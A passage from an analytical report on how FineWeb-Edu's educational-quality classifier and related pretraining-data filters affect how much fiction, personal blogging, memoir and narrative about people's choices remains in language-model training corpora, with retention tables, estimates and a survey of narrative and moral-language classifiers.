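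Qwen also strayed from its instructions. The tea rewrite adds that all three steepings take place "over the course of a single day", and the worksheet rewrite adds a closing sentence recommending the resource to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that the rewrites contain inaccuracies and describe their numbers as approximate. The average rise is only 0.30, and a fair part of it could come from Qwen regularly adding lines about a text's usefulness in class.

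Some of the rewritten pages may have deserved their higher scores. The prompt asks for coherence at the third point, and a muddled page about photosynthesis is more useful to a teacher after someone has tidied it. This reasoning doesn't explain why the tea example also scored higher.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 from each, and repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. Scores rose in every area. In "Books and Literature", almost three quarters of the rewritten pages scored higher than the median original, compared with the half expected if rewriting had no effect.

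This is the closest the study comes to testing fiction, but "Books and Literature" is a subject label, so the result could come entirely from book reviews.

### A hundred pages marked by people

The preference for Wikipedia style could have come from the encoder or from the Llama scores used to train the classifier. To investigate the second possibility, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students on a master's course in natural language processing to score 100 pages using the scoring prompt. Three students scored each page. On average, their scores were 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later model than the one Hugging Face used.

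The gap on ordinary web pages is probably smaller. The two researchers took their sample from the pages whose scores had changed most in the rewriting test, then balanced it so that every Llama score was equally represented. An even spread from 0 to 5 averages 2.5, but Llama's average on Hugging Face's held-out pages works out to 1.3. Lower scores leave less room for marking down, since a page with a 1 can lose at most one point.

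Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that Llama's scores are inflated and that this causes much of the classifier's weakness. The inflation is plausible, at least for this sample, but it doesn't show that Llama's scores are biased toward a particular style. If Llama had added 0.77 points to every page, the pages would still be in the same order, and Hugging Face could have matched the students' standard by raising the threshold. Showing a bias toward Wikipedia style would require human scores for both versions of each page, and the paper gives only the overall average.

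Comparing the gap between human and Llama scores across genres would show whether Llama underrates stories relative to exposition. It would be doing so if people marked textbook-like pages 0.9 below Llama and stories only 0.3 below, but the reverse is just as possible. The result also depends on who does the marking. The markers were students of language technology, and a primary-school teacher who reads fables to pupils every week might score a fable higher than either the students or Llama would.

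Some models also give higher scores than others. Hugging Face found that Llama 3 and the larger Mixtral model it tried gave similar scores, while the smaller Mixtral gave higher ones and didn't fully follow the scale. Averaging all three pushed the scores upward, and models trained on a corpus filtered with the averaged scores performed worse.

### What related classifiers respond to

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that learn from examples of good text rather than from scores. Such a filter learns to distinguish a small reference set, chosen for its quality, from ordinary web text, then keeps the web pages it rates most likely to have come from the reference set. The DCLM filter works this way, keeping text that resembles instruction-and-answer data and popular Reddit explanations.

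An ideal filter of this kind ranks a page x by the ratio

r(x) = p_HQ(x) ÷ p_LQ(x),

where p_HQ is how likely such a page is in the high-quality reference set and p_LQ is how likely it is on the ordinary web. The division has an odd consequence. Suppose personal blogs made up 5% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while laboratory manuals made up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. (These numbers are invented.) The blogs' ratio is 0.5 and the manuals' is 10, so the filter would prefer the manuals, even though blogs are 50 times as common in the set of text it is supposed to imitate. Being common on the web counts against a page.

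Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on data filtered more and more strictly. Scores on a test of school science questions generally rose, but with most of the reference sets, filtering too strictly made the models worse at predicting the reference text. In two cases they predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The team concludes that these filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that the quality they measure has a lot to do with "stylistic or domain similarity".

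The argument about the ratio doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which has no reference set. But here too, a simple model on top of an encoder can sort pages by style or subject and still improve test results, so good results from FineWeb-Edu don't prove that its classifier recognises educational value.

Hugging Face was wary of this kind of bias when it built FineWeb, the parent corpus of FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu card, in a passage taken from the FineWeb card, says the team deliberately avoided filters that compare pages with a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, because such filters remove too much text in some dialects. The educational classifier wasn't trained to look for Wikipedia either, but its scores rise when a page looks more like Wikipedia. If it has the same side effect, the text removed would include dialogue in dialect and blogs written the way people talk,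 though none of these studies measured that.

Whether a filter should prefer encyclopedias depends on its purpose. Sabolčec and colleagues built a classifier that reproduces the FineWeb-Edu scores for text in more than 100 languages. To test it, they had a model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages, on topics from octopuses to the French Revolution, and compared their scores with those of ordinary web pages. The scores separated the two even in languages missing from the classifier's training data, such as Basque. The team considers this a success because it regards the encyclopedia articles as better text, while Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz would presumably see the same preference as part of the problem. The literature topics were novelists such as Toni Morrison and Franz Kafka, so the test covered articles about fiction writers but no fiction.

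A Romanian project suggests that the scoring scale alone doesn't determine which pages pass the filter. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) used Google's Gemma 3 to score about a million Romanian pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale, and trained one small model to predict each page's educational value, topic, format and reading level. Food and dining pages made up similar shares of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but the Romanian classifier increased their share and the English one reduced it.

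Romanian and English food writing may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that one scale treats a kind of page the same way everywhere. The Romanian team also says that a limited range of formats in its training data affects the classifier's accuracy. The team's pages have both format labels and scores, so calculating an error rate for creative writing would take little extra work.

The only averages for a large set of stories come from a classifier with a different definition of educational value. *llm-data-textbook-quality-fasttext-classifier-v2*, an earlier model by kenhktsui, scores text from 0 to 2. A collection of machine-written stories averaged 1.15, below collections of machine-written textbooks and tutorials (1.35 to 1.85) but above FineWeb (1.06) and Wikipedia (0.98). The developer attributes Wikipedia's low average to pages full of match results and film awards. Under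 this kind of scoring, clean, simple stories may well score higher than the average web page but far lower than instructional text.

The same model card gives scores for three encyclopedia-style passages about Arsenal, a London football club. An introduction to the club scored 1.10, a summary of its unbeaten season scored 1.01, and a shot-by-shot account of the opening minutes of a match against Barcelona scored 0.79. The style hardly varies, but the scores fall as the text gets closer to telling events in order. Three passages are too few to settle the question, and the scores might fall because the subjects become less important. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that style alone explains why some narrative scores low.

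### Style, subject and stories

For most pages, subject probably matters more than style. Rewriting left the decision unchanged for about 94% of pages, and science pages scored among the highest in their original form. An average rise of 0.30 would lift a page scoring 2.3 above the threshold, but not a page scoring 0.9. If most stories have raw scores near 1, as most web pages do, their style lowers their scores somewhat but usually isn't what excludes them.

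Telling a story doesn't rule a page out, as the ballooning article in the preview shows. It sets a scene in the present tense, gives a date and a place, and still gets 3.47, presumably because the history of flight is a school subject. (The famous balloon flight of that date actually took off from Versailles, which the score doesn't reflect.)

Pages that sound like explanations also appear to score higher, whether or not the explanation is correct. Another page in the preview, which describes how a Chinese calendar can supposedly predict the sex of an unborn baby, scored 3.13. A newspaper report on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which opens by comparing the moment to landing on the moon, scored 2.59. These are single pages chosen to illustrate the point.

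Separating the effects of voice and subject would take passages that differ in one respect at a time. The same family quarrel could be written in the first person, in the third person and as an encyclopedia entry, and the same narrator could describe a quarrel, a shipwreck and a chemistry experiment. If the narrator's voice were the main obstacle, a new encoder or a wider set of training pages might fix the problem, but if it were the subject, Hugging Face would need a different prompt.

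The other obvious remedy is to rewrite the rejected pages, as builders of training corpora already do to improve weak web text. Rewriting probably improves a muddled page about volcanoes, but a short story rewritten by the rules in this study would become a plot summary that keeps every name, date and event.

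## How much fiction, blogging and memoir survives the cut

Educational scoring removes creative writing and personal blogs at a somewhat higher rate than web text in general, and it keeps professional nonfiction at about twice the general rate. Wettig and colleagues found this by counting page types in a large web corpus before and after running the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Their count doesn't separate novels from song lyrics, or memoir from editorials, and they applied a looser cutoff than FineWeb-Edu does. The corpus had also already passed through several other filters, which remove some stories.

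### Losses before scoring

FineWeb's first filter is a blocklist of adult sites. Penedo and colleagues confirm that it works on web addresses, so it removes every story on a listed fan fiction site, including the chaste ones, and keeps explicit stories on a general archive that isn't listed. They don't report how much text the blocklist removed or whether it covers any fiction archives, so it is possible but unconfirmed that this step removed fan fiction.

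C4, an older web corpus whose rules FineWeb partly adopted, uses a harsher filter that discards every page containing a word from a list of bad words. This would remove many novels for a single swear word. The rule isn't among the C4 filters that Penedo and colleagues describe testing and adopting.

The next rules remove text based on how its lines look on the page. The team wrote three of these itself, and together they removed about 22% of the tokens in the crawl used for testing.

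| FineWeb drops a page if | Tokens removed by this rule alone | Creative writing most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of its lines or fewer end in punctuation | 10.1% | lightly punctuated verse |
| 10% of its characters or more are in repeated lines | 12.5% | songs with a chorus |
| 67% of its lines or more are under 30 characters | 3.4% or 3.7% | haiku, scripts |

The last column is inference from the rules, since the team didn't measure losses by genre. (The paper gives two figures for the third rule, one in the text and one in an appendix.)

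The short-line rule removes less poetry than its wording suggests. A line of a Shakespeare sonnet has about 40 characters and passes easily. In Emily Dickinson's "Because I could not stop for Death", a little under 60% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, so it passes too. The punctuation rule is more likely to remove the poem. In Dickinson's own punctuation, nearly every line ends with a dash or with nothing, and only one of the 24 ends with a full stop. If dashes don't count as end punctuation, a page containing only this version would fail, while the tidied version that her first editors printed would probably pass.

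Song lyrics do worse because choruses repeat. In a song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus sung three times, eight of the 24 lines are repeats, which is about a third of the text and over three times the limit. The same song survives if the site writes "(Chorus)" instead of printing the words again.

Dialogue in prose is mostly safe, because a page fails only if two thirds of its lines are short, and few novelists write a whole chapter that way. Fan fiction in script form, with each speaker's name on its own line, could fail.

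Penedo and colleagues also tried a gentler punctuation rule that spared pages with no end-of-line punctuation. It removed 5.8% of tokens instead of 10.1%, so those pages held about 4.3% of the text. Most of them are presumably menus, lists and tables, with some modern poetry. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, models trained with the stricter rule scored 42.85%, against 42.72% with the gentler one, and the team chose the stricter rule. Deleting every unpunctuated poem on the web would not have counted against a rule unless it lowered those scores.

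Fan fiction may also be missing because its archives block crawlers. The closest evidence is in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, which checked the crawling rules for 25,000 addresses from each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. But the sample includes only pages the classifier had already accepted, and the study doesn't examine fan fiction separately, so the explanation remains unverified.

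Even a confirmed block would explain only part of a gap, because it affects later visits and doesn't delete what Common Crawl already holds. FineWeb uses crawls going back to 2013, so an archive that began blocking in 2023 could still have ten years of stories in the corpus.

### Twenty-four formats before and after the filter

Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text from DataComp-LM, a public testbed for comparing training data. Applying cleaning rules and removing duplicates left 200 billion. They labelled every page by topic and format, scored it with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the cleaned text. They then made a second selection of the same size with the DCLM filter, which favours pages that resemble a reference set.

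The 200 billion tokens were cleaned with rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, so they closely resemble FineWeb but are not a sample of it. They may contain more verse, because FineWeb's own three rules about lines weren't applied.

The table gives each category's share of the corpus before and after filtering. The fourth column gives the category's retention rate, calculated from the other figures.

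| Category | Before | After the FineWeb-Edu classifier | Share of its tokens kept | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 11% | 26.0% |
| Nonfiction writing, including memoir | 6.6% | 13.7% | 31% | 11.0% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 8% | 12.4% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 11% | 3.9% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 5% | 2.8% |
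| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 63% | 6.9% |
| Social life (topic) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4% | 4.4% |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 18% | 7.7% |

The cut keeps about 10.3% of creative writing, or about 0.39 billion of 3.8 billion tokens. This rate is creative writing's amplification factor (1.3 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.68) multiplied by the 15% of all text that the cut keeps. The published shares have only one decimal place, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to 10.9%.

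Creative writing is scarce even in the unfiltered corpus, which has six tokens of product pages for every token of creative writing. Filtering lowers that ratio to about three to one, but it raises the ratio of knowledge articles (encyclopedia-style pages) to creative writing from about two to one to nearly twelve to one.

This cut doesn't seem to penalize fiction more than other text that isn't written to teach. Four formats that mostly explain or inform (knowledge articles, academic writing, tutorials and nonfiction writing) grew from 16.5% of the corpus to 45.3%, while all other formats combined fell to 0.66 of their former share. Creative writing fell to 0.68 of its former share and blogs to 0.71, both slightly smaller drops, and news articles lost a little less than either. User reviews did much worse, with the filter keeping under 2% of them.

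Filtering changed the mix of first-person and informal writing more than it changed fiction. Blogs and comment sections together fell from 31% of the corpus to 21%, while nonfiction writing's share doubled. The ratio of blog tokens to professional nonfiction tokens fell from 3.5 to 1.2. If both formats contain people describing their lives, a larger share of those descriptions in the filtered corpus comes from people who were paid to write them.

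Among topics, social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, kept only 4% of its tokens, less than any of the narrative formats. Literature gained share, but this doesn't show that novels did well, because the topic covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy, and the labelling rules classify a novel by its subject. The contrast between the two topics fits the reading that the scoring prompt gives more points to writing about a story than to the story itself.

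No published figure shows how format and topic combine after filtering. If their effects simply multiplied, the filter would keep just under 3% of creative writing about social life and about 40% of creative writing about science and technology. The real effects won't multiply exactly, but anyone who cares mainly about stories of ordinary people dealing with each other has reason to worry about the first estimate.

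A strict quality cut doesn't have to reduce fiction's share of the data. The DCLM filter discarded just as much text but kept about 43% of creative writing, nearly tripling its share to 5.4%. Wettig and colleagues note that the filter also kept by far the most pages about entertainment and games, and the most comment sections, but they don't explain the difference. A likely cause is the filter's reference text, which consists largely of GPT-4 conversations. People often ask chatbots for stories, and the replies are in fluent, complete prose.

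### What the format labels hide

The 10% figure is an average over everything labelled creative writing, which includes both verse and prose, and survival rates could vary widely within the category. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the category were lyrics and the filter kept 2% of them. It would then have to keep 18.6% of the rest to reach the measured average, and prose fiction would have survived at a higher rate than the web as a whole. If lyrics survived at an above-average rate, the rate for prose fiction would be below 10%.

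Memoir's survival is even harder to estimate because memoir shares the nonfiction category with editorials, obituaries and other professional writing. The category's share of the corpus doubled, but memoir's share could still have fallen by nearly a third. For example, if memoir made up 5% of the category and the filter kept it at the same rate as blogs, it would fall from 0.33% of the corpus to 0.23%. The other 95% of the category would need a retention rate of only 32% to produce the published total.

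Amateur memoir mostly counts as blogging, where the filter kept 11%. That figure is an average for a category that also includes opinion, hobby posts and advice, so it doesn't show how much memoir survives. A blogger's account of her divorce and her notes on repotting orchids have the same label, but the orchid notes probably score higher.

The labels contain errors. A 140-million-parameter model assigned them, imitating Llama-3.1-405B. Wettig and colleagues tested it on pages where the larger model was at least 75% confident, and the two models agreed on the format of 91.8% of them. Agreement was 80.5% for the format the smaller model recognised worst, which the researchers don't name. The test left out the 21% of pages where the larger model was less confident, which probably include borderline cases such as a personal essay that reads like a short story.

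Labelling errors distort the retention rate more in a small category. Suppose the labelling model wrongly labelled one in 200 pages from the other formats as creative writing. If all pages were equally long, those pages would make up about a quarter of the category. If they were also pages like study guides that quote a whole poem, and the filter kept them at the 31% rate of nonfiction, they would supply most of the "creative writing" that survived, and the retention rate of real creative writing would be about 3%. Nothing suggests that the errors are this one-sided, but the labels are uncertain enough that the measured 10% doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%.

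The format labeller processes up to 8,192 tokens of each page, enough for a long chapter, while the educational classifier processes only the first 512. A page that opens with a scholar's introduction to a ghost story and then prints the story could therefore be labelled creative writing but scored on the introduction.

### From the top 15% to the published thresholds

A cut that keeps 15% of the text corresponds to a raw score a little over 2. It lies between the published thresholds of 2 and 3, which keep 36% and about 8.7% of FineWeb. If scores are distributed alike in the two corpora, FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 would have rejected about 40% of the text that Wettig and colleagues selected. Their 1.3% figure for creative writing therefore comes from a looser selection than FineWeb-Edu, the corpus most people use.

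The simplest extrapolation, which doesn't account for this, takes 1.3% of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens and gives about 17 billion tokens of creative writing. The same method gives about 210 billion tokens of personal blogs and 180 billion of nonfiction writing.

A slightly better estimate lets the share change with the cut. If the scores of all text follow a bell curve, and the scores of creative writing follow the same curve shifted downwards, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations (just under a quarter of a point on the scoring scale) reproduces the measured 10.3% against 15%. The same shift then gives an estimate at each published threshold.

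| Cut | All text kept | Creative writing kept | Creative writing's share afterwards | Approximate tokens in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2 | 36% | 28% | 1.5% | 80 billion |
| Top 15% (measured) | 15% | 10% | 1.3% | – |
| Threshold 3 | 8.7% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 16 billion |
| Threshold 4 | about 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.6 billion |

Every row except the second is an estimate. The last row uses the share of held-out pages that the classifier passed at a threshold of 4, because Hugging Face doesn't publish a token count for that threshold.

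The quarter of a point, if it is anywhere near right, is slightly less than the average rise of 0.30 that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz got by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia.

However, the bell curves are an assumption, and a different pair fits the measurement equally well. Creative writing could have the same average score as other text but a spread one fifth narrower, with fewer pages at either extreme. Its share would then be about 1.0% at threshold 3, or 13 to 14 billion tokens, and 0.4% instead of 1.0% at threshold 4. The estimate for FineWeb-Edu, which uses threshold 3, is therefore fairly stable under these assumptions, but the estimate for a stricter corpus is close to a guess.

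Seventeen billion tokens of fiction would fill about 130,000 novels of 100,000 words each, at roughly 130,000 tokens per novel, but many of these tokens are repeats. FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can appear up to 96 times, once per crawl. When Penedo and colleagues tried keeping a single copy of each web address, they removed 71.5% of their tokens. If creative writing repeats at the same rate, the 17 billion tokens contain about 5 billion from distinct addresses. Even those would include some duplicate stories, because sites copy classic novels from one another.

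Most training runs also use only part of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues trained their models on about 29 billion tokens each, a common size for experiments. If creative writing makes up 1.3% of those tokens, a model is trained on less than 0.4 billion tokens of it.

| Training text for a run of 29 billion tokens | Creative writing | Equivalent in novels |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 0.55 billion tokens | 4,200 |
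| Top 15% by FineWeb-Edu score | 0.37 billion tokens | 2,900 |
| Top 15% by DCLM filter | 1.6 billion tokens | 12,000 |

The first two rows differ by 1,300 novels' worth of text, and the last two by about 9,000. For a researcher who wants to train a model on a lot of fiction, choosing between these two filters matters more than deciding whether to use the educational one.

Directly counting the creative writing that passes threshold 3 wouldn't require new labels. The released 200-billion-token corpus is annotated, and the team's pipeline attached the FineWeb-Edu score, format and topic to each page. Anyone able to process that much text could keep the pages with a raw score of at least 2.5 and count the creative writing among them.

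### Other counts that combine format and score

The Romanian project described earlier is the most obvious place to look for a second count, because its pages have both format labels and educational scores. Negoiță and colleagues used the same 24 formats, which include creative writing and personal blogs. But the paper charts only topics before and after a cut at 3.5, and the team labelled the English FineWeb pages used for comparison by topic alone.

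It does report how much Romanian text survives each cut.

| Raw score kept | Tokens | Pages | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and above | 31.6 billion | 18.7 million | 1,690 |
| 2.5 and above | 22.6 billion | 12.0 million | 1,880 |
| 3.0 and above | 15.2 billion | 7.3 million | 2,090 |
| 3.5 and above | 9.2 billion | 3.9 million | 2,350 |
| 4.0 and above | 2.7 billion | 1.0 million | 2,660 |

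The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that higher-scoring pages are longer on average. If the same is true of English pages, a chapter of a novel doesn't score lower merely because it is long.

The reading levels in the Romanian data are more troubling for stories. The project's classifier assigned over 80% of the unfiltered text to primary or middle school. The cut at 3.5 removed most of the preschool and primary-school text, so text for older readers made up more of the corpus. This is odd, because the scale's top mark is for pages perfectly suited to young children. Fairy tales and picture-book stories would presumably be in the two lowest levels, along with a lot of simply written text with no educational content, so the chart can't show whether the filter removed the stories or only the other text.

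Anyone counting formats in this data should check the labels first. The team chose its annotator model using 100 pages that a single student marked. It reports the model's error on educational scores and its 69% accuracy on topics, but not its accuracy on formats.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) and *FLUX* (2026) report format shares for two newer corpora under the same scheme, but don't break them down by educational score. In the Blu-WERP corpus, personal blogs make up 11.5% and nonfiction writing 15.1%, while the paper describes creative writing only as a moderate proportion. In the FLUX corpus, blogs make up 7.7% and nonfiction 12.2%. Both blog shares are below the educational selection's 16.2%, so heavy losses of personal writing aren't peculiar to the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The comparison is loose because the projects began with different text and may have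 counted pages, whereas Wettig and colleagues counted tokens.

*FLUX* groups nonfiction writing and personal blogs together as "narrative and blog-style formats". FineWeb-Edu's filter raised their combined share of the corpus from 29.5% to 29.9%. This may not mean that the share of narrative grew, because the group also includes non-narrative writing, such as an editorial on interest rates.

Larger labelled collections could supply better counts. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) covers 24 trillion tokens and includes a replica of Wettig and colleagues' WebOrganizer format labels, with an extra option for pages that fit no format. It also has quality labels based partly on FineWeb's, but they grade the material's sophistication, so they aren't a substitute for the 0 to 5 score. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released more than three billion page annotations covering 18 properties,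 including content type, educational value and intended audience. They argue that a single quality score hides large differences in what corpora contain. The corpora they name include Nemotron-CC and FinePDFs but not FineWeb-Edu, so counting the stories in FineWeb-Edu would still require running one of their models, the smallest of which has 0.6 billion parameters, on a sample of it.

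## Measuring agents, motives and moral choice in the text that remains

A page's format doesn't show whether it describes people making decisions. Creative writing includes song lyrics about rain, and a personal blog may be mostly about camera lenses, while an encyclopedia article on a famous trial can describe how one juror changed their mind. Measuring how much text about people and their reasons survives educational scoring therefore requires analyzing what the pages say. Johnson and colleagues have done this kind of analysis on the open corpus Dolma. Their methods would also work on FineWeb-Edu, but none of their features measures moral choice, which would need its own label.

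### Rating a three-sentence passage

The team rated passages of three consecutive sentences on nine qualities, scoring each quality from 1 to 5 by how central it was to the passage. Five of the nine concern agency, defined here as how far the text presents characters who perceive, feel, think, change and struggle.

Focalization is the technical term for viewpoint. A sentence reporting that a woman walked through a crowd gets a 1, and one in which she scans the faces, certain that someone is watching her, gets a 5. Emotion covers what characters feel, whether the text describes the feeling directly or only shows signs of it, such as shaking hands. Change of state covers changes in a character's body, mind, relationships or circumstances, including implied changes, such as when the company they work for goes bankrupt. Conflict can be with another person, oneself, an institution or an object,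 such as a printer.

Cognition, the feature closest to motive, combines a character's thoughts, beliefs, reasoning, goals and desires in one score. The team's example of a 5 is a woman who keeps going over a meeting in her head, wondering what she missed, but doesn't choose anything. A passage in which she weighed whether to report a colleague could get the same score.

The other four ratings concern setting: how concrete the language is, how firmly the passage places the reader in a time and in a place, and how much it appeals to the senses.

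Events have separate measures. A model picks out the words that mark events, such as "walked" and "noticed". Labellers then decide which event in a pair started first and whether one caused or enabled the other. A twelfth feature is the number of event words per token.

The rules for events are poorly suited to moral choice. They count only things that actually happen, excluding hypothetical, negated and future events, but a choice usually involves something the person could have done and didn't. For example, a man who decides not to report his brother to the police has produced no event. The rules also forbid causal links between events in the story and acts of speaking or announcing, so a theft followed by a confession would probably count as two unrelated events.

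### From 400 passages to 13 million

The method resembles the one behind FineWeb-Edu, but Johnson and colleagues first had people label some passages, which let them check both models against the human labels.

To build the NarraDolma dataset, the team started with about 51 million passages from 15 million documents. They used an existing classifier to score how likely each passage was to be narrative, then chose about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. They drew three quarters of these from passages that scored above 0.5 and the rest regardless of score.

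For the human labels, the team drew 400 passages in a similar way, with 85% above the cutoff. One of the researchers labelled all of them, and two other people labelled about 120 between them for comparison. Three large models then rated half of the 400. The team chose Google's Gemma 4, which was cheap and agreed with the human ratings about as well as the others did, and had it label 25,000 passages. Two small classifiers, together called NarraBERT, learned from these labels and then rated the full 13 million. (The classifier for events learned from a separate draw of 25,000 passages, because most passages contain fewer than two events.)

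The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

| Feature | Between people | NarraBERT against people |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cognition, including motive | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Change of state | 0.69 | 0.62 |
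| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Place in time | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Place in space | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Sensory detail | 0.65 | 0.52 |

For the order of events and their causal links, NarraBERT's F1 scores were 0.77 and 0.73, against about 0.9 between people.

The classifier scores viewpoint, cognition and conflict accurately enough to compare large groups of pages. It is less reliable for a single passage, where its cognition score is off by an average of 0.6 points. The passages used to check it were mostly narrative, so its accuracy is less certain on product pages and press releases, which make up much more of the web.

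It is unclear whether NarraBERT was trained on Gemma's labels, as the main text describes, or on the hand-labelled passages, as an appendix describes. If the appendix applies to the released version, the classifier may have been tested on some of the passages it was trained on, and the right-hand column would overstate its performance. Anyone planning to reuse the classifier could check this by testing it on a few hundred newly labelled passages, which they would need for FineWeb anyway.

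### Where viewpoint and conflict appear

Most text has very little agency in it. In NarraDolma, the scores for all five agency features cluster near 1, the lowest possible, even though the team deliberately chose mostly narrative passages. A random sample of Dolma would presumably score even lower. Setting scores vary more, since even a press release usually has a date and a place name.

Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections score high on viewpoint. Tutorials score high on concreteness and low on most other features. Among Dolma's sources, Reddit and Project Gutenberg (a library of mostly older books) score high on viewpoint and conflict and lower on placing the reader in time. Wikipedia has the opposite profile.

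These results give some reason to expect less agency in FineWeb-Edu. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the four formats with high viewpoint scores fell from 35% of the text to 22%, and knowledge articles, the format most like Wikipedia, grew about fourfold. But applying one team's averages to another team's corpus can suggest only the direction of the difference, and even that depends on the surviving pages in each format being typical of it.

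Johnson and colleagues measured how much narrative feature scores vary within each category of NarraDolma, in units where 1 is the standard deviation of the whole corpus. The spread is only 0.31 for documentation, so its pages are much alike. For creative writing it is 1.01, so two pages differ about as much as two picked at random from the corpus. The average across formats is 0.89, which squares to 0.79, so a page's format accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its narrative features. This figure is rough because the average covers many features and categories.

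A filter could keep 10% of creative writing and still change what the category contains. For example, it might keep sea stories that explain navigation and drop stories about marriages. If it did the reverse, the count of creative writing would be the same, but the amount of text about people's reasons for acting might differ.

Viewpoint, emotion and cognition mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.82 between viewpoint and cognition. Text that loses its narrator probably also loses much of its reasoning about motives. This would be easy to test on the cup-of-tea note and its encyclopedia-style rewrite.

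Conflict is more independent of viewpoint. Pages about crime and law score high on conflict but quite low on viewpoint. One of the paper's highest-scoring passages on an axis separate from inner life is a court report from Norwich, in which a doorman describes seeing one woman punch another in the face. The report contains a wrongful act, a victim and a verdict, but the passage doesn't describe what the woman who threw the punch was thinking.

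Another printed passage shows how a moral decision can score badly. It is a Reddit post by someone who suffered violence as a child and concludes that healing required forgiving the person responsible. The post sits at the low end of an axis whose high end is a description of autumn leaves in a blustery wind, though its three sentences describe a clear moral choice. Measures of viewpoint and cognition should detect that choice, but they would not distinguish it from a long worry about a job interview.

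Johnson and colleagues warn that, because they over-sampled narrative, their absolute figures don't apply to Dolma as a whole, so the study can't be used to estimate how common any of this is in ordinary web text. They also didn't apply educational scoring to their passages, so their results can't be compared before and after filtering.

### Detectors of moral language

An audit of FineWeb-Edu could use one of several existing classifiers that detect moral content in text. Most are based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

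One of the newest is CHARM (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026, *Less Is Moral*), which is built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news. The main alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that this works better with one prompt for all five foundations than with a separate prompt for each. On Reddit comments, using a single prompt raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Fu and Rizoiu ran CHARM and the prompting method on the same material, and the table shows some of their F1 scores.

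| Text | CHARM | MoVa prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Reddit comments | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| News | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Everyday rules of conduct | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Short scenarios written for psychology experiments | 0.67 | 0.69 |

CHARM does best on tweets and Reddit comments, which it was trained on, and mostly worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, which would include fiction and memoir. None of the test sets in either paper consists of novels, stories or life writing, and the average text length in the sets that Chen and colleagues assembled ranges from about 8 to 109 words.

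Fu and Rizoiu also had three people label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing the classifier's output. The three agreed 83% of the time. The classifier scored tweets they labeled as expressing a given foundation higher than tweets they didn't about 84% of the time, but its average precision, which reflects how many of its top-ranked tweets are correct, was only 0.56. The researchers advise caution about rare categories, and moral choice is likely to be rare on the web.

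Even a perfect detector of this kind would not measure whether a text shows someone making a moral choice. Chen and colleagues print a tweet that blames America's problems with the police on bad parenting and tells people to teach their children to obey the law. The tweet is correctly labelled for authority, but nobody in it faces a decision. The invented novel opening about the brother and the deeds contains almost no moral words. A corpus full of angry political comment could therefore score far higher than a library of novels.

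*MoVa* includes one dataset about choices, with 1,767 pairs of situations and actions. Its labels show which everyday moral rules an action involves, such as keeping promises or not causing pain. In one example, someone has promised to look after their grandfather's dog, discovers an allergy and finds the dog a new home. Human labellers connected this with the rule about doing one's duty, but the model did not. The situation is quite similar to those in fiction, but much simpler than most of them.

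### Labelling a choice

*MOKA* (2023) labels moral actions in more detail. It defines a moral event as an action with a moral agent, who performs or enables it, and moral patients, who feel its effects. Labellers mark both, along with the words that describe the action, its moral quality, and whether it really happened. This last label is useful because it allows for acts that someone only threatens or considers. But the scheme doesn't record whether the agent had reasons or alternatives, so it would cover the punch in Norwich as readily as a long struggle with conscience.

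Each story in *Moral Stories* (2020) has seven sentences, which give a norm, a situation, the main character's goal, an action that achieves it and respects the norm, an action that achieves it but breaks the norm, and the consequence of each action. Real fiction rarely shows both actions, so a reader of the ferry scene has to infer that the brother could have burned the deeds as he said.
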